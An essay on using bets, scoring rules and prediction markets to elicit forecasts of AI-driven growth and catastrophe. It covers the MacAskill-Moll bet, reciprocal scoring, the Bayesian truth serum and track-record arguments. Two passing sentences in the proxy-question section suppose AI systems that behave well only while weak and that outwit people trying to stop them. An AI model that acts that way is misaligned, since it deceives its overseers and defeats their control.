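Bond yields reflect investors' views on growth, inflation and government debt as well as on survival. Two people who disagree about AI can instead bet on a narrower event that would leave them both alive, so that the winner can spend the money. In one such bet, agreed on the social network X in August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on explosive economic growth in the United States, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it.

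Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter a year or more earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population includes only human beings, even if official statistics later add AI systems. Moll stands to lose $40,000 to MacAskill or win $10,000 from him. At the same odds, Ho stands to lose $100,000 each to Albanie and Cohen or win $25,000 from each. All sums rise with consumer prices. Nobody has put any money aside, so the winners will have to rely on the losers' concern for their reputations.

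### What a bet on growth reveals

MacAskill's side risks one dollar to win four, so the break-even probability is 20%. But if explosive growth makes people much richer, the winnings will matter less to them, which raises the break-even probability.

| Value of a dollar after explosive growth, compared with otherwise | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| twice as much | 11% |
| the same | 20% |
| half as much | 33% |
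| a quarter as much | 50% |

The adjustment affects both sides. If everyone involved thinks a dollar would be worth half as much after such growth, MacAskill's side needs to believe the growth is at least 33% likely. Moll and Ho could accept the bet even if they thought it 30% likely, because the money they would pay out would be worth less to them.

A dollar would probably lose less than half its value, though. If equal percentage changes in spending matter equally to someone, a dollar is worth half as much to her only once her spending has doubled. The bet settles as soon as official figures show the 15% rise, and a person who is 15% richer values a dollar only about 13% less. The break-even probability is then 22%. Someone who lost her job to AI during the boom might even value the money more than before. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats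 to humanity's survival, so their value to him depends on how much good the charity could do with $40,000 once the boom had started.

The timing helps his side a little, because he could win in 2030 but can't lose until early 2034. For someone who discounts at 5% a year, a four-year gap lowers the break-even probability from 20% to 17%.

The bet is good evidence of how likely the five consider explosive growth, but almost none of how likely they consider a catastrophe, because someone who expects a boom and then extinction should take the same side as someone who expects a boom and then a golden age. Extinction without a boom cancels the bet, as it does a market contract. A woman who thinks explosive growth 18% likely by the deadline and sudden extinction 20% likely should therefore join MacAskill's side, because she would put the chance of explosive growth at 22.5% (18 / 80) if the bet isn't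 cancelled. An observer couldn't tell from her choice that she fears extinction.

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does include a disaster. Under the terms Caplan published in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, the world's real output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Output would have to grow about 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years, and Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every previous twenty-year period. Caplan judges the result himself and has agreed to count production that official statistics might miss, such as AI systems building things in space for their own purposes.

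Karnofsky's break-even probability is 1 / 6, or about 17%, for boom and collapse combined. Covering both outcomes suits his view, since he told Caplan that he hadn't decided whether the changes would be very good or very bad, but it makes his acceptance harder to interpret. Suppose a dollar would be worth half as much to him after a boom as in an ordinary 2044, and three times as much after a collapse. If he thought only a boom was possible, he should accept if he gave it a probability of at least 29%. If he thought only a collapse was possible, 6% would be enough. The chance of extinction doesn't affect these thresholds, because the stakes are void if either man dies before the bet is settled.

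Short-term bets on AI's effects provide even less evidence about catastrophe. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered a bet covering the next three years to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer calls "tomorrow will be mostly like today" the safest assumption and complains that hardly anyone takes scepticism about AI seriously.

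Alexander expects enormous changes, but not necessarily within three years. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. He gives only a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than three years after it becomes able to. Interpolating between his dates gives roughly a 30% chance of such AI by early 2029. Even if every quick adoption finished in time, the chance of AI doing half of all knowledge work by early 2029 would be less than 8%. He could therefore turn down an even-money bet on that outcome without contradicting anything he has written about AI's long-run importance or dangers.

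### Betting on the policies that might save us

Simon Lermen, who doubts that prepaid bets can work, has proposed that pessimists bet on events that would make survival more likely. A pessimist might bet that the United States will ban new data centres, or that it will sign a serious agreement on AI with China. She wins money if the policy passes, in which case she expects to live long enough to enjoy it, and loses money if the policy fails, in which case she expects to die soon.

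Suppose she thinks a ban is 20% likely by 2030, and that any money she has then will go towards her old age. She puts her chance of reaching old age at 90% with the ban and 40% without it. The most she should pay for a contract worth $1 if the ban passes is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.36,

or 36 cents, although she thinks the ban only 20% likely. If the market price is 25 cents, she has a good reason to buy. Her opponent doesn't need to be an enthusiast for fast AI development, since anyone who thinks the ban is less than 25% likely will do.

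Lermen's proposal therefore gives the pessimist winnings she can use, but her bet doesn't show that she fears AI. A lobbyist who doesn't fear AI but thinks the ban is 30% likely would buy the same contract at 25 cents.

The calculation also depends on when she would spend the money. If she planned to spend her winnings on a holiday in 2031 and expected any disaster to come later, a dollar would be worth the same to her with or without the ban, so she should pay at most 20 cents.

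One reader objected that it is hard to tell in which world money is most valuable. For someone who wants to spend it on making AI safer, money may do the most good when a decent policy passes or narrowly fails. It may do little if excellent policies pass, because the danger is over, or if nothing comes close to passing, because money can't change the outcome. Lermen answered that he meant money for the pessimist's own use, which is a simpler case. Another reader had doubts about even this case, because a ban might give researchers time to build superintelligent AI that serves everyone, and money might then buy little except prestige.

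Another objection is that such purchases could distort the market. If people like the woman in the example are the main buyers, a contract on a ban could sell for close to 36 cents when everyone thinks the ban is 20% likely, which would mislead officials and companies that rely on the price. The reader who raised this objection wondered whether the distortion could be used to measure how frightened the buyers were, for instance if many contracts on safety policies sold for 36 cents and only a fifth of the policies passed. But the excess might equally come from wishful thinking, campaigning, or the overpricing of long shots that Page and Clemen found on Intrade.

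Another complaint was that a $100 bet on a ban gives everyone on the other side a $100 incentive to prevent it, and ties up money the pessimist could have given to campaigners. Neither effect matters at that size, but both might if millions were at stake.

### Asking people who will know more

Bettors can also bet on the odds that people will offer later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. Fox suggests this in *Bets on an Extreme Future* and quotes one version, in which the bettors agree on twenty younger people whose judgement they both respect and ask them in 2040 which of two kinds of advanced AI they think will come first.

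Fox also describes Robin Hanson's idea of a market in tickets to a survival shelter. A ticket holder gets a place in the shelter instead of money, so the prize is valuable exactly when disaster strikes. Fox points out that ticket prices can reflect only the fear of disasters in which a shelter helps, the holder can reach it in time and the guards still honour tickets. Prices would also depend on how much people will pay to stay alive, which differs greatly between rich and poor.

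Betting on later opinion also lets a researcher pay forecasters this year for their views on the year 2100, because the later opinion settles the bet and nobody needs to observe the event.

Ordinary scoring rules can't stand in for a bet on extinction, because the forecaster can use her payment only if humanity survives. Suppose an employer pays her $1 minus the square of her error, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. If she reports a probability p of extinction and humanity survives, she receives 1 − p² dollars. If humanity dies out, she receives nothing she can use. She therefore does best financially by reporting zero, however worried she is. Lehmann (2024) makes the same point in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* about an employee who will be paid only if her company isn't bankrupt by payday. If her boss asks how likely bankruptcy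 is, she does best financially by saying it can't happen.

Lehmann reviews more than 25 schemes that pay people by comparing their answers with other people's. He concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them.

### Reciprocal scoring

Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock introduced reciprocal scoring in 2021. It works as follows:

1. The organiser randomly divides skilled forecasters into two groups.
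2. Every forecaster gives a probability for the same question.
3. The organiser works out the median of each group.
4. The members of each group earn more the closer their own median is to the other group's.

A forecaster's best answer is the number she expects the other group to produce. This matches her honest opinion only if she thinks the other group will weigh the evidence as she does, or at least that its errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If she believes that extinction is 10% likely but expects the other group to say 2%, she earns more by saying 2%. She can also expect to do worse if she adjusts her answer for information that only she has, because the other group's median can't reflect it.

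Neither group is penalized for an error that both share. If the true risk is 10% and both medians are 1%, everyone receives the maximum reward. Using medians also limits how much an alarmed forecaster can influence her group's forecast. In a group of twenty-one whose median is 2%, a member who believes the risk is 20% has the same effect on the median whether she reports 20% or 60%.

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online, who each worked on ten forecasting tasks. People in one condition received flat pay, those in another were paid for accuracy, and those in the third, the reciprocal condition, were told that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. Lehmann reports that people in the reciprocal condition were significantly more accurate than those on flat pay. They were slightly less accurate than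 those paid for accuracy, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources.

This is encouraging, but Lehmann notes that the experiment left out the method's distinctive feature, which is that two equal groups predict each other. The participants instead predicted a separate team of expert superforecasters, whom they may have trusted to be closer to the truth than they were themselves. The organisers also scored those superforecasters on real outcomes. Nobody has that link to reality on a question about extinction, and two groups of equals may have much less reason to treat each other's median as the truth.

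In a separate study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various Covid policies would affect deaths. The two teams' medians were similar. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under another policy, so the agreement could come from shared knowledge or shared mistakes.

The same ambiguity affects a finding from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the forecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave the lowest probabilities of AI risk. People predict the majority's view more easily when they share it, so this pattern would appear whether the low probabilities were correct or merely common.

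Lehmann describes better evidence on rare events from Atanasov and colleagues. They studied a related rule that scores each person against a combination of everyone's forecasts. On low-probability events, the rule improved accuracy about as much as scoring against real outcomes did. But those events were ordinary enough that the researchers could check the answers and the forecasters could draw on experience of similar events.

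### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each person says what she believes and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The answers have to be categories, such as "the risk is above 5%" and "the risk is 5% or below".

Let x be the share of people who actually choose an answer, and y the average share that people predicted for it (Prelec uses the geometric mean). Anyone who chose that answer receives

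ln(x / y),

plus a separate reward for the accuracy of her prediction about the others. Suppose 30% of people say that the risk is above 5%, and the average prediction was 20%. Each of them scores ln(30 / 20), or about 0.41. The 70% who chose the lower answer score about −0.13, because people had expected roughly 80% to choose it.

Honest answers score well because people's own opinions affect their estimates of how common those opinions are. A forecaster who finds the danger convincing has one more reason than those who disagree to think that others will find it convincing too. She therefore expects her answer to be more common than people predict on average, so answering honestly gives her the best chance of a positive score. A minority opinion can also score well, unlike in reciprocal scoring. She can report her own belief in the first question and her guess at the consensus in the second.

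The proof assumes that everybody else answers honestly, that there are many respondents, and that they all started from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before anyone received private information. It also assumes that people who give the same answer drew the same conclusions from what they learned. Lehmann says that published data often show people with very different priors. People who disagree about extinction seem likely to have such priors, since someone who starts out thinking extinction is almost impossible and someone who starts at 50% can read the same papers and remain far apart.

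When these conditions fail, a forecaster can earn more by guessing which answer will be surprisingly common than by answering honestly. Someone who suspects that worried experts usually hide their fears could expect "above 5%" to be surprisingly common when they answer in private. She would then expect to earn more by choosing it, even if she thinks the risk is tiny. A group can also agree on a false answer and earn at least as much as they would by being honest.

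The scores cannot reveal an error that all the forecasters share. If they have all read the same mistaken calculation, they can all answer honestly and still score well.

The serum's formula is hard to explain, so researchers usually just tell people that they will earn most by answering truthfully, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. Most experiments therefore don't really test the formula. This instruction does reduce boasting. In a study by Weaver and Prelec, people who actually had to donate gave away 44% of their earnings. People asked hypothetically said they would give 77%, but those also told that honest answers would earn the most said 47%. The serum was less effective in another study, where 81% of students said they would vote to fund a public good without it and 66% with it, compared with 40% when the vote was real.

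These results suggest that the method could make posturing expensive, as Tabarrok wanted bets to do. Someone who says 50% on television but privately believes 5% might then report 5%. But the people in these experiments already knew the answers, because the questions were about their own intentions or which names they recognised. Rewarding forecasters for honesty can't give them knowledge about extinction that nobody has.

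Lehmann also reports a problem with peer prediction, a simpler relative of the serum that pays people for answers that help predict someone else's. When Gao and colleagues had people play it repeatedly for money, the players soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, while a comparison group paid a flat fee was more truthful. But the game made coordination unusually easy, and telling the truth took no effort, so a flat fee may do worse when forecasters have to spend days on research.

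### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that pays forecasters according to its last forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, gives one probability and leaves. The market has a fixed chance of closing after each forecast, so nobody knows who will be last. If that chance is 5%, a market collects twenty forecasts on average.

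The final forecast r then takes the place of the truth. A forecaster who changed the probability from q₀ to q receives

r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)),

which is positive if she moved it towards the final forecast without going too far past it. Suppose the probability of some disaster stood at 5% and she raised it to 10%. If the last forecaster says 12%, she earns 0.036, or $36 if the organiser pays $1,000 per point. If the last forecaster says 3%, she loses $32.

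The last few people before the close receive a flat fee instead. Otherwise, a forecaster near the end could profit by misleading the person whose answer decides her pay. If enough well-informed people come after her, their knowledge outweighs her influence on the final forecast, and her best guess at that forecast is her own probability.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each person then does best by being honest if everyone else is honest. They assume that forecasters are rational, care only about their average winnings and share a prior. They also assume that each forecaster has a separate piece of evidence, independent of the others' given the true answer.

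A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that this is a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by guessing what others will choose. Suppose everyone else thinks the Democrats have a 10% chance of winning an election, while he thinks they have a 90% chance. He raises the forecast to 90%, the next person returns it to 10%, and the last person keeps it there. By the formula, he loses about $1,760, roughly fifty times what the forecaster above gained from her small improvement.

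Other readers answered that the market pays nothing to people who repeat the consensus, since they don't move the forecast. That is an advantage over simpler schemes, where everyone can earn the maximum by giving the same uninformative answer. But if the man who disagrees expects the next forecaster to think he is a crank, he still does better by repeating 10% and earning nothing than by saying what he believes. The theory excludes his case by assuming that everyone shares a prior, so that the next forecaster would conclude from his 90% that he had strong evidence, and would stay close to it.

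Arguments about extinction also circulate among the same few hundred people, so independent evidence is scarce. Suppose the forecast starts at 5% and one essay, properly weighed, should double the odds, raising the forecast to about 9.5%. If ten forecasters have read the essay and each treats it as fresh evidence, the odds double ten times and the forecast ends at 98%. The final forecast would make all their mistakes look correct, and the market would pay most of the forecasters. An essay that wrongly dismissed the danger could push the forecast towards zero in the same way.

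### Can small disasters tell us about large ones?

Forecasters can also bet on a proxy question, which real events can settle and which seems informative about a question that people can't settle. One of Lermen's readers offered to bet that AI would cause more than 0.001 deaths per 100,000 people by 2050, which is about 80 people worldwide. If the toll were near that threshold, people would still be alive to settle the bet.

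The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, started a large collection of such forecasts on 11 September 2026. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a website that publishes weekly forecasts from several leading AI models. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives probabilities with short reasons. The models also answer conditional questions, such as how the risks would change if AI advanced faster than expected.

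The economist and columnist Tim Harford reports that the questions cover disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. In September 2026, the models' estimates of the chance of AI causing a disaster of the largest size were below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Their estimate for a disaster of that size from any cause was 8.5% by 2050. Harford sees an advantage in the questions about smaller disasters, because people can observe the answers and might learn something about the larger risks.

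How much a bet on another event would reveal about belief in extinction depends on how the two events are connected. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the answers that the institute's panel of human experts gave in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the general public 35%. The experts gave only a 2% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

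Any catastrophe of that size would include at least 50 deaths. Someone who held both median views would therefore put the chance of a catastrophe, given a smaller AI disaster, at 2 / 62, or about 3%. If the smaller disaster happened, she should raise her forecast only from 2% to about 3%, so although the proxy can be settled, that result would teach her very little.

Someone could try to learn more from the sizes of many small disasters. For some wars and natural disasters, the number of events that kill more than x people falls roughly in proportion to x^−a, for some constant a. The experts' 62% corresponds to an average of 0.97 events by 2050. If the same pattern held for AI, and all of those events killed at least 50 people, the chance of one that killed 800 million would be

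1 − exp(−0.97 × (800,000,000 / 50)^−a).

| Value of a | Chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.000006% |

A slight error in *a* changes the answer greatly, and nobody could estimate it well from a handful of accidents. The formula also assumes that one process produces disasters of every size, but the experts expected the smaller events to come mostly from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. A power cut might kill 60 people because engineers trusted faulty software, while an AI that kills everyone would probably have to outwit people who were trying to stop it. Years without small disasters might mean that AI is safe, or that dangerous systems behave well only while they are weak.

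Small disasters can make large ones less likely if they frighten governments into passing protective laws, as some of the experts expected early accidents to do. If they are right, a wave of accidents in 2028 should raise the forecast of catastrophe less than one would infer from the accident figures alone, and might lower it.

The speed of AI progress looks like a more useful proxy. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Learning which of these happened should therefore change an expert's forecast more than a disaster with 50 deaths would. Bets on explosive growth also bear indirectly on catastrophic risk, but only for people who think faster AI progress raises that risk.

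AI models may be poor judges of that link for now. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that they did significantly worse on conditional ones. A model told to assume very fast AI progress tends to raise every AI-related probability without working out the consequences. The models in the ensemble also learned from much of the same text, so their agreement confirms less than agreement among people with separate evidence would.

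AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, unlike almost all other quantitative forecasts, don't come from a validated model or method. Proxy questions answer part of this objection, because by 2030 anyone will be able to check who was right about accidents and the pace of progress. But two forecasters can give the same correct answers to all of those questions even if one puts the risk of catastrophe from fast progress at 5% and the other at 50%.

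## Can a record on resolved questions vouch for forecasts of catastrophe?

If the world is still intact on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky and Colbourn will owe Caplan money, and many people will say this proves him right. Bayes' rule shows how strongly that outcome would support him. An observer should multiply her odds between two forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened.

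Someone who put the chance of doom by 2030 at 50% gave survival a 50% chance, while someone who put it at 1% gave survival a 99% chance. Survival shifts the odds between them toward the optimist by 0.99 / 0.5, or about two to one. The table assumes an observer who at first finds a pessimist and an optimist equally credible.

| Pessimist's probability of doom | Optimist's probability | Shift towards the optimist if the world survives | Observer's confidence in the optimist afterwards |
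|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| 50% | 1% | 2 to 1 | 66% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.01 to 1 | 50.2% |

If the world survives, that is strong evidence against a forecaster who was almost certain of catastrophe, but very weak evidence against one who gave it a 10% chance, because she expected survival.

If Caplan wins his bet with Yudkowsky, that will be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast. At a discount rate of 3%, Yudkowsky's acceptance implied only that he put the probability of doom above about 27%. An observer who credits him with exactly that figure should shift her odds by a factor of less than 1.4 towards a forecaster who said 1%.

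Evidence against pessimists accumulates as predicted catastrophes fail to occur, but mostly against the confident ones. Suppose the world survives four successive five-year periods. The evidence then favors a forecaster who gave a 1% chance of doom in each period over one who gave 50% by about 15 to one. It favors the same forecaster over one who gave 10% by less than 1.5 to one.

### Forecasts that nobody can see come true

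If doom came before 2030, the same arithmetic would favour the 50% forecaster by fifty to one, but nobody would be alive to calculate it. People can therefore only ever see a forecast of extinction fail. Long Bets, a website for public wagers on the distant future, hosted a bet of this kind on whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. The Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020) mentions that the bet had recently come to term and that the Earth had survived.

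If a thousand planets each had a 10% risk of losing all their inhabitants this century, about 900 would still be inhabited at the end of it. On each of those, a forecaster who had said 1% would have a better record than one who had said 10%, and one who had said 0% would have the best record of all, even though 10% was correct. Common scoring rules also make the difference look larger than the evidence justifies. Under a rule that penalises the square of the error, the 10% forecaster's penalty is a hundred times the 1% forecaster's, although survival is only 1.1 times as likely if the risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 10%.

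The simplest way to allow for this is to ignore who won and use the ratios in the table. Some researchers would go further. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of 67 published claims about existential hazards, describes an "anthropic shadow" over the historical record. People can't find an event in their own past that would have prevented them from existing, however likely it was. If survivors were bound to observe survival, that observation doesn't favour any forecaster, and the two-to-one shift disappears.

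That seems too strong for a bet between living people. A woman could have decided in 2017 what she would conclude if she were still alive in 2030, and she was more likely to be alive then if the optimists were right. The shadow is a more serious problem for the distant past, because some disasters would have left nobody to study it. Either way, the table gives the most an optimist can claim from survival.

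Observers can also judge pessimists on events that people survive, such as near misses. Beard and colleagues cite Gordon Woo, who argues that analysts should sometimes count near misses because historical records probably contain too few very rare events. Someone who feared nuclear war in a year with several false alarms would then get some credit. But someone has to judge how close each near miss came to catastrophe, and people who disagree about the risk will probably disagree about that too.

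### How many uneventful questions are enough?

Most forecasts of catastrophe are small probabilities, and only a long record can test those. If an event has probability q on each of n independent questions, the chance that it never happens is (1 − q)^n. To rule out a rate of q with 95% confidence, this chance has to be below 5%, which requires

n > ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q.

| Rate to rule out | Independent questions needed, with no events |
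|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A forecaster who gives 0.1% to each of 300 dangers, none of which happens, has shown that the average rate is probably below 1%, but not that 0.1% is right. She could also fail this test by bad luck, because even if 0.1% is exactly right, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 300 events happens. After one event, she would need about 470 questions in total to rule out a rate of 1%.

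We can count years instead of resolved questions. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945. If the risk was the same every year and independent across years, that record rules out only a yearly risk above about 3.6%. It can't distinguish Shapira's estimate of a 1% yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe from an estimate a tenth as large.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because catastrophic risks often share causes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that companies keep some technology under control, in which case none of 300 possible accidents can happen. If they lose control, each accident is 10% likely, so each has a 1% chance overall. If the 300 were independent, the chance that none of them happened would be about 5%. With the shared cause, it is 90%. A record with no accidents would therefore not show that the rate was below 1%, because all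 300 outcomes depended on whether the companies kept control. Questions about AI accidents, AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI takeovers are probably related in this way, as are questions about several wars that could start from the same crisis.

### Ten years of metal prices

Public arguments about doomsayers usually rest on far fewer than 300 cases, and often on one. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon issued a challenge to people who thought the Earth was running out of resources. As the environmental scientist Donella Meadows tells it, they could choose any resource and any future date, and he would pay them if its price had gone up by then. Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, accepted with John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year term. By 1990 the metals had become much cheaper after adjusting for inflation,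 and Simon won.

Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) notes that people have often cited the result to argue that environmentalists are misguided doomsayers. In *Luck or skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) used the prices of the five metals from 1900 to 2008 to check how the same bet would have gone in other years, starting a new bet every year.

| | Ten-year bets | 25-year bets |
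|---|---|---|
| Number of periods | 99 | 84 |
| Share that Ehrlich would have won | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| His average return | 12.8% | 15.0% |

The decade from 1980 was one of Ehrlich's 15 worst. Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky.

Kiel and colleagues are right that one decade proves little, but their figures don't show that Ehrlich had the better side. The 99 periods overlap, so neighbouring bets share nine of their ten years, and the data contain only ten separate decades. If a coin toss had decided each decade, Ehrlich would have had a 38% chance of winning at least six. An earlier study they cite looked at ten separate decades and found that Simon would have won five by large margins, and would also have won a single bet over the whole century.

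The average return depends heavily on one commodity boom. In an earlier draft that used prices only up to 2007, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) found an average of 10.5% over 98 periods. If they changed nothing else, the one period they added, from 1998 to 2008, must have returned about 240%.

A later paper, *Better lucky than good* (2022), considers what the two men could have known in 1980. It treats Simon as an investor who sold Ehrlich's metals short, and finds that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his portfolio carefully. This tests skill better than counting decades does, because it doesn't judge either man by information he lacked.

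Even a thousand such bets would be little evidence of whether a growing population leads to disaster. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that prices show how scarce one resource is compared with others, not how scarce resources are overall. If all resources became scarcer together, a bet on five metals might not reveal it. Metal prices were a proxy for the larger danger, and the two sides never agreed on how much the result should change anyone's mind about that danger.

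Ehrlich and Simon couldn't agree on another proxy either. *Care to Wager Again* recounts that Ehrlich and a colleague offered Simon a second bet, which he refused in 1995. The bet covered 15 trends from 1994 to 2004, and Legal Planet lists some of them, including more carbon dioxide, higher temperatures, fewer species and wider gaps in wealth. Simon thought the trends were too remote from human welfare. His objection was reasonable, since carbon dioxide can rise while people live longer and eat better, but Ehrlich could have made a similar objection to using the price of tin. People agree only to bets that each side expects to win, so the bets they make are a biased sample of their disagreements.

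Pessimists have won some of these bets. Meadows describes a $100 wager on global temperature, which the climate scientist James Hansen won within six months because 1990 was the warmest year on all three of the measures they used. His opponent, Ellsaesser, paid and said, "I think he lucked out." Simon had won his bet a few months earlier, so a count of victories would have shown optimists and pessimists tied.

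### A bet on a laboratory disaster

The astronomer Martin Rees predicted on Long Bets that one act of bioterrorism or one biological accident would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him. In *Wagering on catastrophe* (2021), an article he wrote with Pinker, Rees says he fervently hoped to lose.

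The bet reveals little about how likely either man thought the disaster was. Long Bets requires even stakes and gives the winnings to charity, so Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* suggests using easy bets there to double one's donations. Pinker's acceptance is consistent with his giving the disaster any probability below 50%. He went further in his published argument, writing that the odds are against any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before.

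Covid-19 then killed well over a million people in the second half of 2020. Rees had worded the prediction to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither man thought they could dismiss a leak from a Wuhan laboratory, so they agreed to wait.

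According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that Covid more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Pinker (2024) says in *Betting men* that they borrowed the criterion and deadline from a Metaculus question because their own terms were too vague to settle the bet. Metaculus's *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved "no" in January 2025, so Pinker won under the agreed rule.

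Ridley calls this the wrong result. He went through the list of agencies and found that hardly any were ever likely to take a position. The Chinese agency would not blame a Chinese laboratory, Public Health England had ceased to exist, and most of the others had expressed no view. Pinker told him that he would "now go with .6 for the lab leak", and Rees also thought the odds had come to favour it. At the end of 2024, then, both bettors thought Rees's prediction had probably come true, but both expected him to lose the bet.

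A few weeks later the CIA also judged a laboratory origin more likely, though with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency based this on new analysis of existing intelligence and still considered both explanations plausible. The CIA is not a public health agency, so its judgment would not have counted even if it had come in time.

Anyone keeping a record of forecasts has to decide what to enter for this bet. Suppose Rees had given the disaster a probability of 50% and Pinker 5%. Proof of a laboratory origin would then favour Rees by ten to one, and proof of a natural origin would favour Pinker by about two to one. An observer who started out undecided between them and shares Pinker's 0.6 probability of a laboratory origin should now be about 68% confident in Rees, even though Pinker won the bet.

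Doubtful resolutions matter most when the events in question are rare. If one question in 500 wrongly resolves as "yes", a set of 3,000 questions will contain about six false events, so nobody could use it to rule out an event rate of 0.1%.

Researchers who estimate the same danger without waiting for a result have not done better. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that experiments with dangerous influenza viruses will start a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that safety measures then fail, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

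### Does accuracy on near questions carry over?

Since nobody can score forecasts for 2100, researchers have asked whether people with a good record on nearer questions lean towards one view of the distant ones. The largest attempt to find out is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants and 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

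Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions too distant to settle, the organisers used reciprocal scoring.

The median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki reports medians of 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, and reports that months of debate hardly brought the two groups closer together. Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle the disagreement either, because it would reduce the odds favoring the 6% forecast over the 1% forecast by only about a twentieth.

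By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who routinely predicts that nothing will happen scores well on such questions whether or not she understands the danger.

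Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
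| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, an observer could multiply the ratios and favour the experts by about 65 to one. But nearly all of them reflect the same fact, that language models improved faster than expected. Counted as a single question, they favour the experts by about 2.5 to one.

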